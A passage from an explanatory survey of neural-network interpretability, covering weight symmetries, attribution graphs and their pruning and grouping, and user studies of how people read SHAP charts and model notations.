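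Fan and colleagues then removed the lowest-ranked nodes and retrained the networks. Errors were lower with ShapKAN than with the original score on all four test functions. The gap was clear for the product of two inputs (0.00031 against 0.00055), but for the other three functions it was smaller than the standard deviation of the original method's results. They also extracted formulas after scoring the nodes on half the range. For the product, the nodes kept by ShapKAN gave the correct formula plus a small constant, while those kept by the original score gave −0.01·x2 + 0.01·e^x1 plus a constant. For two of the four functions, both methods kept the same nodes. Extracting formulas requires manual choices, so each result comes from a single network.

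In a KAN with one hidden layer and one output, like those in these tests, the output is a sum with one term per hidden node. A node therefore adds the same amount regardless of which nodes were added before it, and its Shapley value is just the average of its term. Shifting h2 by 10 and back doesn't affect this average, which is an advantage over the original score. But a node that adds 1 in half the cases and subtracts 1 in the other half gets a score of zero. Adding 10 to one node's outgoing function and subtracting 10 from another's also changes both scores, even though the output stays the same.

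Global scores depend on the data, so some change between the ranges is expected. But if two equivalent networks get different scores on the same data, the difference can't be due to what they compute.

### What is left to interpret?

The symmetries also affect the activations, which researchers often use to work out what a hidden layer represents. A common method compares the lists of activations for two inputs. In the example, these lists are (3, 2) for (1, 1, 1) and (3, 0) for (1, 1, −2), and their cosine similarity is 0.83, where 1 means they have the same direction. Scaling h1 by 10 raises the similarity to almost 1, which makes the inputs look nearly identical, while scaling it by 0.1 lowers the similarity to 0.15, which makes them look almost unrelated.

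Theiss and colleagues describe a layer by a table of the similarity between every pair of test inputs. They prove that, if there are few enough inputs, a sufficiently wide ReLU network can be rewritten so that its table correlates almost perfectly, either positively or negatively, with any chosen table. By their formula, seven hidden units are enough for the example network and four test inputs that don't lie in one plane.

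In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its weights until the activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before. This change preserved only the classifications, but Braun and colleagues also produced a similarity table unrelated to the task using changes that preserve the network's function exactly.

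The hidden layers of equivalent networks do have some properties in common. The output of the example network bends where 2·x1 + x2 = 0 and where x2 + x3 = 0, because a ReLU switches on or off there. Every equivalent ReLU network with one hidden layer needs at least one unit for each bend, and the combined strength of the units at a bend is fixed. In the version with four hidden units, two produce these bends, and the bends of the other two cancel. A drawing that merged units with the same bend and left out those that cancel would show the same two nodes for every version. In trained networks, however, units are rarely exact duplicates, so someone has to decide how closely they must match before the drawing merges them or leaves them out.

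Another option is to interpret networks at a more abstract level. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes a model's interpretation from its circuits and representations, and defines when two interpretations are equivalent. On this view, different diagrams may reflect the same explanation.

### Does training favour some versions over others?

The usual reply to these results is that training reaches some equivalent networks more often than others. The elephants, for example, appear only in networks deliberately built to contain them. Many training programs use weight decay, which penalises large weights. In the example, the squared weights add up to 9 in the original version, 503 after h1 is scaled by 10, and 7.3 in the balanced version, which is the minimum. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all equivalent networks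 with the smallest possible sum of squared weights have the same similarity table. Units that contribute nothing disappear, and each remaining feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the function.

Braun and colleagues found another reason to expect orderly networks. In linear networks with one hidden layer, random noise in the weights does the least damage when the activations and outgoing weights are small. Minimising this damage again determines the similarity table, but robustness to input noise and accuracy on new data do not.

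Training can also favour some versions without any explicit penalty. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, trained networks to reproduce their input from noisy examples. The simplest network multiplies the input by two weights in turn, so it is correct whenever their product is 1. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are equally accurate, much like the original and rescaled h1. Under stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small random batch of data, the weights quickly reached a product of 1, then drifted through other correct pairs until they got to (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

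Arditi and colleagues attribute the drift to the size and randomness of the steps, which together act roughly like a penalty on the average squared slope of the error. For the correct pairs, this average is 4·(w1² + w2²), which is 8 at (1, 1) and about 400 at (10, 0.1).

In their larger networks, the version that training arrives at depends on more than the function. When some outputs had noisier labels than others, the first layer stretched those directions more. By their formula, 16 times the noise variance gives twice the stretch. Weight decay reduced this effect but didn't remove it. All these networks approximate the same function, so a picture of their weights would partly reflect how noisy the labels were.

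The pull towards balance can also be weak. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports that linear networks with unbalanced starting weights became more balanced during training, but never as balanced as networks that started balanced. Most of the improvement was relative, because the weights grew while the difference between layers didn't shrink much. For ReLU networks, Lebeurrier and colleagues point out that two equivalent sets of starting weights generally lead to different training paths. If h1 starts ten times larger, the slope for its outgoing weight is ten times as steep and the slopes for its incoming weights are a tenth as steep, so the two networks compute different functions after just one step.

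The reply is even weaker for networks that only have to agree on the training data. *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2024) counts the independent ways in which small changes to the weights can alter a network's outputs on a dataset. The example network has 11 weights and biases, including the zeros, but four training cases allow at most four such ways. That leaves at least seven independent ways to change the weights slightly without affecting those four outputs. In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits, the count fell during training, so the trained networks had more ways to change their weights without affecting the outputs than the untrained ones did.

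## How are networks with millions of connections drawn?

A full node-link diagram becomes unreadable long before a network reaches the size of a modern model. Liu, Shi and colleagues pointed out in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) that image classifiers could already have tens or hundreds of layers, thousands of hidden units per layer and millions of connections. A 4K screen has about 8.3 million pixels, so one million lines would get only about eight pixels each, and even a small language model has over a billion weights.

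The drawing can be made smaller by grouping similar parts into one node, pruning the parts that matter least, or showing only what happens for one input, but each method loses information. Merging h1 and h2 in the example network would put the two opposing effects of x2 on the same line, where they could cancel. A drawing for only the input (1, 1, −2) could leave out h2, which is inactive for that input, but it would not show what h2 does for other inputs.

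### Grouping units and bundling lines

CNNVis, the program that Liu, Shi and colleagues built for image classifiers, relies mainly on grouping. It clusters the layers and keeps one representative of each cluster. It then clusters the hidden units within each of these layers and draws each cluster as a node. Inside each node, small pictures show what some of the units respond to, and a matrix shows their activations, reordered to make patterns visible.

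There can still be too many lines between the clusters, so CNNVis bundles them. It uses biclustering, which finds a set of units in one layer and a set in the next that have strong connections to each other. All the lines between the two sets then run through one bundle. If 20 units all connect to 30 others, drawing each connection separately would take 600 lines, but a bundle needs only 20 lines going in and 30 coming out. However, readers can no longer see the individual weights.

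CNNVis lets users move units between clusters, because the clustering is sometimes wrong. One expert found a detector of colour patches among units that mostly detected stripes, and moved it to a cluster of colour detectors. The program also helped experts see that several units in an overfitted network (one that had learned its training data too closely) had learned the same thing, so some were redundant. Six researchers helped to design CNNVis over twelve months, and three of them are co-authors of the paper. The generally favourable reactions of experts are therefore only weak evidence that it would help other people.

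This kind of grouping works best when the units are easy to describe. In language models, many hidden units respond to several unrelated concepts, and a cluster of such units is no easier to label than its members.

### From a language model to an attribution graph

Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in March 2025, use all three remedies. Most of their nodes are learned features, so the first step is to train a second model that extracts these features from the original network.

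This second model is called a cross-layer transcoder. It learns to imitate the outputs of the language model's MLP layers. Each learned feature reads the running total x that passes between the layers, at one particular layer, and calculates its activation:

a = JumpReLU(e · x)

Here e is a list of numbers describing what the feature responds to, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. An active feature multiplies its activation by other fixed lists of numbers and adds the results to the imitated outputs of the MLP layer at that point and every later MLP layer. Training reduces the difference between the imitated and true outputs, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token (a word or part of a word).

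The replacement model is the original model with its MLP layers replaced by the transcoder. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half of the test prompts. These prompts excluded cases where the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the two would probably match more often on ordinary text. But a graph of the replacement model alone would often explain an answer the original didn't give.

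Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. It adds the transcoder's errors back as constants. It also uses fixed values from the original run for the attention patterns and for the numbers the model divides by to keep its activations on a similar scale. The local model's output for that prompt then equals the original's exactly. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

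The graph has four types of node:

- Embedding nodes stand for the tokens of the prompt.
- Feature nodes stand for learned features active at a particular token. A feature that is active at two tokens has two nodes.
- Error nodes stand for the corrections. They have lines going out but none coming in, because nothing in the graph explains them.
- Output nodes stand for the most likely next tokens.

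### What the edges mean

The edge from a feature s to a later node t has the weight

A = a_s · w_st

where a_s is the activation of s and w_st is a virtual weight. No such weight is stored in the model. It combines every direct route from s to t, including routes through the frozen attention heads but not through other learned features.

Suppose s and t are at the same token and no attention head is involved. If s writes (0.5, 0) to one layer and (0.25, 0.5) to the next, it adds (0.75, 0.5) in total. If t reads the running total with the list (1, 2), the virtual weight is 0.75·1 + 0.5·2 = 1.75. If s has an activation of 4, the edge weight is 4·1.75 = 7.

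Between one learned feature and the next, the local model only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds. The total that reaches t, called its pre-activation, is therefore the sum of its incoming edges:

pre-activation of t = Σ_s a_s · w_st

The example network has the same property. At (1, 1, −2), the edges into h2 have weights of 1 and −2, which sum to −1, the value that enters the ReLU. In this respect an attribution graph is more exact than a drawing of raw weights, because a reader can add up the edges into a node to get its value.

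Edge attribution patching scores every edge by its effect on the final output, which takes only one backward pass. An edge in an attribution graph instead measures the effect on the next node, so the program needs a backward pass for every node that receives edges. For long prompts, it can start at the output and compute the incoming edges of only the most influential nodes.

### Pruning the graph

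Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide which to keep, the pruning algorithm estimates how much each node influences the output through all possible paths:

1. It replaces every edge weight with its absolute value, then divides the edges entering each node by their sum. The results are shares that add up to 1.
2. It multiplies the shares along each path to the output and adds up the paths from each node. With the shares in a matrix S, the sum is S + S² + S³ + …, which equals (I − S)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix. If there are several output nodes, each counts in proportion to its probability.
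3. It sorts the nodes by influence and keeps the highest ones until they account for 80% of the total.
4. It scores each remaining edge by its share multiplied by the influence of the node it enters, and keeps the edges that account for 98% of that total.

For the example network at (1, 1, 1), the edges entering y have weights of 3 and −2, so their shares are 0.6 and 0.4. The influence scores are:

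| Node | Calculation | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3/5 | 0.6 |
| h2 | 2/5 | 0.4 |
| x1 | 2/3 · 0.6 | 0.4 |
| x2 | 1/3 · 0.6 + 1/2 · 0.4 | 0.4 |
| x3 | 1/2 · 0.4 | 0.2 |

The calculation resembles the modified version of Garson's algorithm, but it uses activations as well as weights. x2 scores as high as x1 even though its two effects cancel at this input. This is useful for a drawing because it keeps x2 in the graph, where a reader can see both of its paths. But a reader can't tell from a high influence score whether removing the node would change the output.

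With the default settings, pruning reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by about 20%. Ameisen and colleagues chose these settings by hand. They also pruned one graph to four different sizes, for a prompt in which the model completes the acronym of the International Advanced Security Group:

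| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that does not come from errors, weighted by each node's influence. Pruned nodes count as errors. Pruning a graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowers completeness by 17 percentage points, and then halving the graph lowers it by another 12. Many prompts produce much larger graphs, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges after pruning.

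The type of transcoder also affects the size of the graph. A per-layer transcoder, in which each feature writes only to its own layer, takes less compute to train but gives longer paths. On a prompt asking which country Copenhagen belongs to, it produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features at the first layer. In the longer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark also strengthened each other in turn. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can't show this interaction, which may be real.

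### The layout and the interface

The full graph has the prompt at the bottom and the output at the top, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. A node's position therefore shows where in the text and how deep in the model the feature is active, whereas the order of hidden units in a small network diagram is arbitrary.

A reader explores the graph by clicking instead of trying to follow all the lines. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that computes the graphs and opens them in an interface with four panes. The first shows the whole graph and has a control for how much to prune. The second lists the nodes that most affect the selected node, and those it most affects. The third shows text passages that strongly activate the selected feature, and the next tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. In the fourth,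 the user can collect, name and group important nodes in a smaller graph.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the library and a version on the website Neuronpedia, where people can make graphs without writing code. By August 2025, users had made more than 7,000 graphs, according to a joint review by researchers from five organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath.

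### The acronym example, checked by intervention

The graph for the acronym "DAG" has a path from each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group. Three learned features are active at the word Digital, each for a different spelling or context. These differences don't matter for this prompt, because all three features promote the same later features for words starting with D. Ameisen and colleagues therefore grouped the three into a supernode. Other supernodes are "say D_", "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", where the underscore stands for any letter. The final diagram has about one box for each step of the explanation.

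To check the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of the activations of each supernode's features in the original model and compared the results with the graph. Suppressing the features for a word also weakened the features for its first letter, and suppressing either Digital or Analytics weakened "say DA_". Suppressing "say _A" barely changed the output. That supernode contains only one feature, while "say D_" contains six. When they multiplied the "say _A" feature's activation by −5 instead of −1, the output did change.

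These checks are less strict than they may appear. The experiments kept the attention patterns frozen, so the direct effect of one feature on the next was almost certain to match the graph. Only effects two or more steps away are a real test. For each supernode, Ameisen and colleagues also chose the range of layers with the largest effect on the output. They often had to push activations well below zero to change the answer, perhaps because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

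To test the graphs' accuracy more broadly, researchers ablated every feature on 20 prompts and measured the change in later features. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. The researchers also made the same interventions in the original model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew quickly over the following layers, so short paths through a graph are more reliable than long ones.

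Other teams have repeated some of the experiments on public models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained features for Texas between the input Dallas and the answer Austin. When the team suppressed these features and strengthened the ones for California, the most likely answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which had a probability of 30%.

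### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes are the most visible gap in these graphs. In one test, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malicious software, disguising the request with scrambled words and capital letters. The model refused, but almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what in the text had led to the refusal. The joint review reports that error nodes often prevent researchers from tracing the important paths.

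Frozen attention causes a less obvious gap, because the graph can look complete even when it omits the main step. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph has lines from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. Likewise, when Claude 3.5 Haiku chose answer B in a question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model copied the letter B, but not how it identified 1945 as the right year.

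A newer type of graph also includes learned features for the attention layers, which the research group OpenMOSS trained. Neuronpedia now supports these graphs for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. A reader who selects an attention feature can see which pairs of features contribute most to its attention from one token to another (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). There is much more to display with pairs, because a hundred features at each of two tokens form 10,000 pairs.

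Graphs of active features also leave out inactive ones, although a feature's inactivity may be the reason for an answer. For the input (1, 1, −2), a graph of the example network's active nodes would have no line from x3, even though x3 keeps h2 inactive. Similarly, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for declining to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Ameisen and colleagues found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented name Michael Batkin, focusing on features active in at least one prompt of each pair.

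Finally, each graph covers one prompt. The joint review compares it to a record of one run of a program: it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds in general. Drawing the virtual weights between all the features would seem to solve this, but many large virtual weights connect features that are never active together, so they never affect anything. One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight V by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

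adjusted weight = V · mean(a_s · a_t) / mean(a_t)

For a feature that promotes the names of games, this adjustment removed many unrelated connections and left more that made sense. But it also hides the connection when one feature always prevents another from activating, because the two are never active together. Restricting the graph to one subject worked better. For sums of two numbers below 100, most of the connections between features were interpretable, such as those from features for adding 6 and 9 to features for results ending in 5.

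### Who groups the nodes?

Supernodes make a graph readable, but creating them takes time. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites an estimate of about two hours of expert work per prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic clustering methods, but none could produce all the groupings they needed. They wanted the members of a group to promote each other and to affect later nodes in the same direction. By this rule, h1 and h2 should not share a supernode, because one raises the output and the other lowers it.

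Three projects from 2026 automate the grouping in different ways. Birardi and Paulo test each feature on a few extra prompts and use fixed rules to turn its pattern of activity into a label. For the question about Dallas, one feature was weakly active at the word "is", which was not enough to tell what it did. On five related prompts, it was most active at words such as "the" and "is" just before the word "capital", so it was labelled "Say (capital)". Features with the same label and role form a supernode. Anyone who disagrees with a label can look up which rule produced it.

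For the Dallas prompt, their program sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. A person had sorted only 21 features into five supernodes. The automatic version explained more of the graph, with a completeness of 0.83 compared with 0.70 for the manual version, but it also used over 20 times as many features.

To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to change the answer for other states to Austin by suppressing one set of features and amplifying another. This worked for 40 of 49 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random features never worked. A state counted as a success if any of several combinations of groups worked, so the rates are higher than a single attempt would give. The method did less well on some other subjects. Attempts to replace one painter's first name with another's succeeded only 19% of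 the time.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, compare what hidden units do instead of the texts that activate them. For each unit, they calculate how much each input token contributes to its activation and how much the unit contributes to each possible output. Two units then have two similarity scores, p for their inputs and q for their outputs. Negative scores become zero, and the program combines them with the harmonic mean:

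similarity = 2·p·q / (p + q)

The similarity is high only if both scores are high. In the example network at (1, 1, 1), the inputs contribute (2, 1, 0) to h1 and (0, 1, 1) to h2, which gives a p of 0.32. But h1 contributes 3 to the output and h2 contributes −2, so q is negative and is set to zero. The similarity is therefore zero, and the program would keep the two units apart.

On questions about state capitals, with 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had completely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method. A language model then labelled the groups. Each label's score measured how closely another model, given the label, could predict the real contributions. For contributions from the input, automatic and human labels did about equally well (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78). For contributions to the output, the automatic labels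 did better (0.81 against 0.65). Part of this advantage may come from generating several labels for each group and keeping the one with the highest score.

The simplest method is to have a language model describe and group the features. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five example texts and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. The model then grouped the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, added the rest in batches, and finally merged or removed some groups. A graph with 40 to 80 features cost about 5 cents, and one with about 585 features cost 60 cents.

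They tested this on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, in which the model has to work out a state or country before it can name the capital. The program produced a supernode for the state or country in 97 cases. It missed the relevant features in two others, and in the last case the pruned graph didn't contain any. Suppressing these supernodes made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

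Patel and colleagues also compared their automatic groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs. A language model read a description of a group and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 83% of the time for automatic groups based on the top 100 features and 67% of the time for human-made ones. This test favours the automatic groups because it uses the same kind of descriptions that the program sorted. When the model had to recognise example texts instead, it scored about 82% for both.

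The capital questions are an easy case because anyone checking the graph already knows which step to look for. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show how the model adds. People who group nodes by hand often use the lines between features and each feature's position in the text, but the program ignores both.

Cheap labelling makes it possible to search many graphs. Patel and colleagues labelled 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had a language model choose the ten most interesting, and found two worth describing. In one, the text described a highway that follows "the North", and Gemma 2 2B continued it with "Fork". Many features for rivers were active, although the text had not mentioned water. The full continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River", so the model may have been preparing for the word "River".

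### Drawing the model's own parts

All graphs of learned features depend on a second model, which takes time to train and may work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with two million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours to train on a powerful graphics processor. Drawing the model's own hidden units avoids both problems, if the graph is small enough and the units can be labelled.

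*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that circuits of ordinary hidden units are about as sparse as circuits of features learned by sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders. ADAG, by the same team, builds on this result. It scores each unit in the MLP layers by activation times gradient and keeps those that account for more than 0.5% of the output. It has no error nodes for missing activations, because the original model does the calculation. The scores are still approximate, because ADAG simplifies the attention layers and other nonlinear steps when it works backwards from the output.

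Labelling hidden units remains difficult. Ameisen and colleagues found learned features much easier to interpret than hidden units, even after removing the units' weaker activations, so a small graph of hidden units can still be hard to understand. ADAG addresses this by labelling each unit by its role in the task. Arora and colleagues also found that, beyond the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the eight tokens before a unit's strongest activation are often not enough to explain it, so people who look only at the nearby text may choose the wrong label.

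Researchers can also train a model that is easier to draw. In a weight-sparse transformer, most of the weights are exactly zero, so most of the possible lines don't exist, just as the example network has no line from x3 to h1. Neuronpedia displays one such model, which Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained on Python code in 2025. Vertical lines represent the channels that carry numbers from layer to layer. The selected hidden unit is in the middle. The channels it reads from are above it, and the ones it writes to are below. Other units that use the same channels appear at the sides with their labels.

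In this model, both positive and negative activations are meaningful, so the display shows examples of each. One hidden unit activates most positively for the Python keyword "for" and most negatively for the function "sorted". Because the model has so few weights, researchers have begun to study them individually, by setting one to zero and finding the texts where this changes the prediction. Lin and colleagues advise caution with this display because nobody has fully validated it. It also covers only the MLP layers, and a small model trained for this purpose doesn't help anyone who needs to understand an existing one.

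### Two ways to draw a circuit

Neuronpedia and CircuitKIT, the software by Seth and colleagues, both draw parts of language models as node-link diagrams, but the same visual property can mean different things in each:

| | Neuronpedia | CircuitKIT |
|---|---|---|
| What a node stands for | A learned feature at one token | A whole attention head or MLP layer |
| What the scores describe | One prompt | A set of examples of one task |
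| Type of node | Shape: circles for MLP features, triangles for attention features | Colour |
| Importance of a node | Determines whether the node appears | Size |
| Strength of an edge | Ranked list for the selected node | Opacity |

CircuitKIT's graph is easier to take in at first sight because the large nodes stand out and weak edges fade. But each node is a large part of the model, which may do many unrelated things in other texts. A reader can learn that an attention head in layer 9 matters without learning what it does. A Neuronpedia graph takes more work to read, but every node comes with example texts that suggest a meaning.

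CircuitKIT's graphs also become crowded. Seth and colleagues print one for a model with only five layers, which they chose to keep the graph legible. To compare methods on the 12-layer GPT-2 small, they leave out the edges and use a grid with one cell for each of the 144 attention heads, plus a strip for the 12 MLP layers. Dark cells mark the 15 highest-scoring components, and coloured outlines mark the heads that earlier researchers had identified. The grid can't show how the components work together, but it shows that 12 of CD-T's 15 highest-scoring components were MLP layers, which helps to explain why CD-T found none of the known heads.

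## What do readers understand from these displays?

Few experiments have tested how well people understand pictures of neural networks. Most related studies used simpler models, such as linear regression or decision trees, and asked about the importance of inputs rather than hidden units or connections. Their results are still useful because a chart of importance scores looks the same whatever the model.

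### Charts of input importance

Software for Shapley values usually offers three charts for a single prediction: a bar chart, a waterfall plot and a force plot. The waterfall plot puts the bars end to end, leading from the model's average prediction to its prediction for this case. The force plot joins the bars into one strip, with positive contributions on one side of the prediction and negative ones on the other.

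For the example network at (1, 1, 1), with an all-zero baseline, the Shapley values of the three inputs are 2, 0 and −1. A waterfall plot would start at the baseline output of 0, rise to 2 and fall to 1. A reader of the bar chart would have to add the values in their head.

Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, tested whether the more elaborate charts help. Their model predicted house prices in Boston from 12 inputs and consisted of boosted decision trees, not a neural network. The 267 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each saw two of the three charts and answered nine questions about each one. Two questions asked which inputs mattered most, four asked about the direction of an effect, and three asked about the combined effect of several inputs. The published regression implies these chances of a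 correct answer for a typical participant, averaged over the first and second chart:

| Questions about | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most important inputs | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| The direction of an effect | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Combined effects | 49% | 56% | 40% |

People did best with the waterfall plot on combined effects, but the difference is not statistically significant. They did slightly better with it than with the bar chart when it was the second chart they saw. People had trouble with the force plot mainly when they saw it first. Those who had already worked with another chart read it about as well as the other charts.

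Collaris and colleagues then redesigned two of the charts and tested them on 279 new participants. The new waterfall plot ran from top to bottom, and the new force plot put positive contributions on the right. Neither change improved the scores. The force plot no longer looked much worse than the other charts, but the evidence for a real difference between the two experiments was weak. The force plot was the only chart with a horizontal layout, which may explain some of its poor results. Collaris and colleagues recommend avoiding force plots and tentatively prefer bar charts, which are simpler than waterfall plots and work about as well.

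Across both experiments, people who reported knowing more about AI found the charts more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

The most striking mistake was to use the chart to predict the effect of changing an input. When asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased, 91% of participants expected it to rise or fall. The chart can't show this, because a Shapley value describes the contribution of an input's present value, not the effect of changing it. At (1, 1, −2), for example, x3 has a Shapley value of 0.5, so its bar would point to the right, but no increase in x3 raises the output. A small increase has no effect, and increasing x3 to 1 lowers the output from 3 to 1.

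Collaris and colleagues suspect that many people relied on common sense, for instance that more crime makes houses cheaper. Everyone in the experiments saw a chart, so we can't tell how many would have given the same answer without one.

Bar charts may work well partly because there is so little in them to take in. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, propose a way to measure this visual load. They work with additive models, in which each input has its own graph and the output is the sum of the values read from the graphs. A curve counts as one chunk plus one more for every turning point, so a curve that rises, falls and rises again counts as three. The total load is proportional to

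(chunks in all curves) + α · (number of straight-line graphs) + β · (number of bars)

The researchers measured how long people took to read and memorise the graphs, and used these times to set α and β. Their program then smooths some curves, turns others into bars and drops the least useful inputs. They conclude from simulations and a study with 398 people that this can reduce the load on readers without making the explanation less accurate, or make it more accurate without adding to the load.

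By this count, the pruned Kolmogorov-Arnold network for exp(sin(π·s) + t²) has six chunks when both inputs run from −1 to 1: three for the sine, two for the parabola and one for the exponential. Six is probably too low, because a reader of this network has to carry the result of two curves over to a third, whereas a reader of an additive model only looks up each value separately and adds them. The measure also does not count the lines between nodes, so it would have to be extended to describe a network diagram.

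### One model in different notations

The same model can affect people's decisions differently depending on how it is written. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman presented one model either as logical rules or as a score formula. Suppose a model answers yes when a patient has at least two of the symptoms A, B and C. The rules would be "A and B, or A and C, or B and C". The score formula would give one point per symptom and answer yes at two points.

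Participants relied more on the model when they saw the score formula, but they also made more serious errors. When the formula had fractional numbers instead of whole ones, they behaved much as they did with the rules. Both notations always gave the same answers, so the difference can't come from the model itself. Simple whole numbers may have made the formula look more dependable than it was.

This model was not a neural network, but the same question applies to equivalent networks. People might trust the example network with weights of 2, 1 and −1 more than the rescaled version with 20, 10 and 0.1, although the first set of weights is no more correct.

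*Does Representation Matter?* (Nikolov, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, compared algebraic and geometric lessons on regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, as weight decay does. The L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' sizes, and the L2 penalty is the sum of their squares. L1 tends to make some weights exactly zero, which would remove their lines from a network diagram, while L2 only makes the weights smaller.

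The algebraic lesson explained L1 and L2 regularisation through the formula and a worked example of predicting salary from age. The geometric lesson used a model with only two weights, so every possible model is a point on a plane. Each ellipse connects points with equal prediction error. L2 restricts the weights to a circle, while L1 restricts them to a diamond with its corners on the axes. The ellipses often touch the diamond first at a corner, where one of the weights is zero.

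Twenty students took part, ten for each lesson. The algebraic group did better overall, most clearly on questions about concepts. The groups did not differ reliably on solving problems, and the result for applying the ideas to new situations was inconclusive. In groups this small, a few unusually strong or weak students could affect the result. The algebraic lesson also had three interactive graphics and the geometric one had only one, so the study does not cleanly compare formulas with pictures. Neither lesson taught or tested neural networks.

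In a larger experiment, Wang, Ma and colleagues (*GRAPHIONALE*, 2026) asked 204 people to answer verbal and visual reasoning questions with the help of a language model. The model's reasons appeared either as ordinary text or as a graph of short statements, with different lines for support and objection.

For verbal questions, the graphs improved trust calibration, meaning how well people's trust in the model matched whether it was right. The benefit was larger on hard questions and for people who scored higher on analytical thinking. But people found the graphs more demanding and less satisfying than text. For visual questions, the graphs made calibration worse, but people found them more engaging and helpful. In both cases, people preferred the format that led to poorer decisions, so readers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a display.

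Each node in these graphs is a statement from a written argument, which may differ from the calculation that produced the answer. A language model is a neural network, but the graphs don't show its hidden units or weights, so the experiment is about reading a graph of an argument, not of a network.

*GNN 101* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a website that teaches students about graph neural networks by showing the calculations in a real one. These networks process data that already has the form of a graph, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A typical layer combines each node's numbers with those of its neighbours, multiplies the result by learned weights and applies an activation function. When a student selects part of the formula, the website highlights the corresponding part of the picture. Students can also switch between a node-link diagram and a matrix. The nodes in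 the diagram represent parts of the data, such as atoms, rather than hidden units.

Lu and colleagues reviewed 17 existing tutorials and found formulas in 15 of them, but pictures of real data in only four. They then tried the website in user studies with students and teaching assistants, and in courses at three universities, and report that it was usable and effective. But observing a course can't show how much students learn from the link between formula and picture, because they also hear lectures and do exercises. Lu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which students who only watched visualisations learned no more than students with conventional materials.

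In *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing*, Small, Xuan and colleagues (2023) propose a more direct comparison. They would show people the same simple model as a formula, a graphic and a text, and find out how easy each is to understand. The paper describes the method but does not report results.

### Missed mistakes and overconfidence

One reason to show people the inside of a model is to help them notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated apartment prices using a linear regression model with either two or eight inputs. Some saw the model's coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. Every group saw the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour had to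 come from the display.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. For each apartment, people with a model guessed the model's prediction, then saw it and estimated the price themselves. Those who could see the coefficients of the two-input model were the best at guessing their model's predictions. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-input model. On ordinary apartments, both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied their model's predictions.

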